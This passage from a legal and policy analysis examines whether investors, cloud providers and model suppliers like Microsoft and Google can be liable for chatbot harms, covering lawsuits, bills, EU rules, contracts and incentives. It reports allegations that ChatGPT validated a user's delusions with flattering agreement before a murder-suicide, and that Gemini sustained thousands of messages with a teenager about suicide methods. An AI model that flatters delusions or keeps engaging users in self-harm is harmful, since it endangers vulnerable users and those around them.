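In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The bank acting as executor of Adams's will sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. It alleged that the chatbot had fed Soelberg's delusions, for instance by telling him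 that a blinking printer was a surveillance device.

The executor's most important allegation against Microsoft concerned product approval rather than money or chips. The suit alleges that Microsoft reviewed and signed off on GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Fortune (2025) adds that Microsoft allegedly approved the model's 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated".

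If that is true, the claim is stronger than Garcia's against Google in one important way. Garcia had to connect research on LaMDA with a product that another company released later, while Adams's executor alleges that Microsoft knew of a problem with GPT-4o itself and had a say in its release. Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models, so Microsoft plausibly saw GPT-4o before the public did. The board's existence does not show what its members knew about the testing.

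The executor would have difficulty proving causation. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times after its release in May 2024, and Soelberg's conversations were mainly in 2025. Microsoft could argue that any dangerous flattery came from a later version it had not approved, and that OpenAI would have released the model without its agreement. The companies' contracts with each other, and the board's minutes if it kept any, would be important evidence on both points.

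Microsoft did not immediately reply to a request for comment when the executor sued. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether Microsoft can be liable for harm caused by ChatGPT. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over the same deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was deciding whether a federal case could proceed alongside similar state cases, not who was responsible for GPT-4o.

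A state court in San Francisco is handling many of the ChatGPT injury suits together, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, and it may rule on the claims against Microsoft. In July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

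Many people who sue OpenAI do not sue Microsoft. Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother, blames ChatGPT for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI's operations as "powered by Microsoft" but appears not to name Microsoft as a defendant, although the same group helped Garcia sue Google. The Florida Attorney General likewise sued OpenAI companies and Altman in June 2026. One likely reason for leaving Microsoft out is that OpenAI, unlike Character Technologies, is rich enough to pay large damages itself.

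Plaintiffs have also sued investors, mostly without naming them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, listed ten "John Doe Investors" as defendants in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Plaintiffs can easily add such placeholders, but to win against an investor, the Raines would have to identify one that had done more than invest, for example by pressing OpenAI to cut its safety tests short.

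In a very different case, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for betraying its charitable purpose and accused Microsoft, an investor, of aiding and abetting. In January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his claims before trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In May the jurors found that he had sued too late, so the claim against Microsoft failed too. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI. The case shows that an aiding-and-abetting claim against an AI company's backer can reach trial, but it leaves open whether one can succeed on the merits.

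No court seems to have followed or rejected Conway's reasoning about Google. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, called her order an apparent "watershed" but thought it too early to say whether Florida was leading a trend or would be an exception.

### Google as the maker

Google's position is much simpler in the suits over Gemini, its own AI model. In March 2026, Edelson filed what it calls the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, on behalf of the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025.

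The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, identified only as Emma, sued Google in a California court on 2 November. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on her school Chromebook, but she could still reach the AI tools in Google Search, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reports that she allegedly exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many of them about anxiety, depression and ways to kill herself.

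On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document called "Funeral", and the school told Emma's parents. Her mother logged into Emma's account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father stepped in. Google said it was taking the claims very seriously and that its AI search mode had safeguards against self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Emma had been able to return to the subject repeatedly.

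The suit is a product liability case now in federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Google built the model, put it into search, chose the safeguards and decided which tools to turn off by default for students, so Emma's parents do not need a legal theory connecting Google to another company's chatbot. Google announced that week it would disable some of the tools for students, but not the AI features in search.

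Google can still argue that its search tools are a service rather than a product, that their answers are protected speech, or that something else caused Emma's crisis. It might also blame the school for leaving search enabled. But it cannot claim that it had no role in designing or managing those tools, as it did with Character.AI.

Another group of parents sued Google on 1 December over its efforts to distribute AI tools to schoolchildren, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026). As large companies put chatbots into products that children already use, more of the suits against them may be over their own products rather than their ties to a startup.

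### Bills and new laws

Several proposed laws would settle part of the question. One is the AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and other faults. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

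The bill would help the boy's parents if Alder had supplied the model, because they would not have to argue that software is a product. It would help less if Alder had only provided money or chips. The bill mainly covers developers and deployers, so courts would probably still decide the liability of investors and cloud companies under the older rules.

California has passed two narrower laws, both in force since January 2026. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, meaning the companies that make them available to users, to take precautions over suicide and self-harm, and it lets people sue if a breach injures them. That definition fits Finch much better than Alder. AB 316 stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This could matter to a model supplier, but the supplier would keep its other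 defences, including that it did not cause the harm.

The European Union has gone furthest, with a new Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product and covers medically recognised harm to mental health. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. A digital service can count as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

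That definition resembles the claim that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. It is uncertain whether renting out computing power would count as such a service, and the service would also have to be defective. Chips that work as ordered are probably not defective, even if the customer's chatbot causes harm. A supplier of a defective model would face a greater risk of liability, and it could not use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

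### Contracts and insurance

Companies can still use contracts to decide which of them ultimately pays. In 2023 Microsoft and Google both promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their generative AI, but those promises do not cover claims by families whose children have been hurt.

For other harms, cloud contracts often require the customer instead to cover the cloud company's losses if someone sues over the customer's app. This promise, called an indemnity, would let Alder ask Finch to repay whatever Alder had to pay the boy's family. But it is worth little if Finch is bankrupt, which is also when the family is most likely to pursue Alder.

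Finch could buy insurance, and Alder could require it to, but cover may become harder to get. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A startup whose insurer adopts one may have no cover for the harm its chatbot is most likely to do. There is little public evidence that cloud companies have rewritten their contracts because of the Florida order, though most large contracts are private.

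### Whether backers should be liable

The argument for making backers liable is that they can often prevent harm with little effort. Google reportedly prompted Character.AI to strengthen its filters by warning it in early 2024. A warning from a company that a startup depends on can work faster than a regulator or a court. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement issued with one of Garcia's lawyers, welcomed the decision to keep Google in the case.

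A backer's liability can matter when a startup is "judgment-proof", the economists' term for a company that cannot pay for the harm it does. Suppose Finch has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a $400,000 safety review would cut this to 1%. The review would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, more than it would cost. But Finch has only $5 million to lose, so the review would save it just $50,000 on average, and it has no financial reason to pay for one. If Alder, its backer, had to pay the other $45 million, the review would save Alder $450,000 on average, so Alder would gain by paying for the review itself.

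The opposing argument depends on Alder having many customers. Suppose it supplies 1,000 startups and only one is dangerous, but Alder cannot tell which. Reviewing them all would cost $400 million and prevent the same $500,000 of harm. Alder would do better to stop serving companion chatbots, including useful ones, or to supply only startups rich enough to pay their own damages. Goldman's fear that model makers would keep their models for their own products is a version of this argument.

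An accomplice claim requires actual knowledge, which partly reconciles the two. Alder would have to act on what it learned about one startup, but would not have to inspect 1,000. Strict liability for a defective model does not require knowledge, so Goldman's worry applies more to companies that supply models than to those that rent out chips.

But if liability depends on what a company knew, companies have a reason not to investigate risks. Garcia used warnings by Google's own researchers as evidence against the company, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that such research should never be written down. Joint safety boards pose the same problem, because a company that reviews a startup's model badly may be worse off in court than one that never reviewed it. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring checks on the riskiest uses, such as companion chatbots for children, so that a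 backer could not protect itself by staying ignorant. They would then have to decide how much checking is reasonable for a company that supplies chips but cannot read users' conversations.
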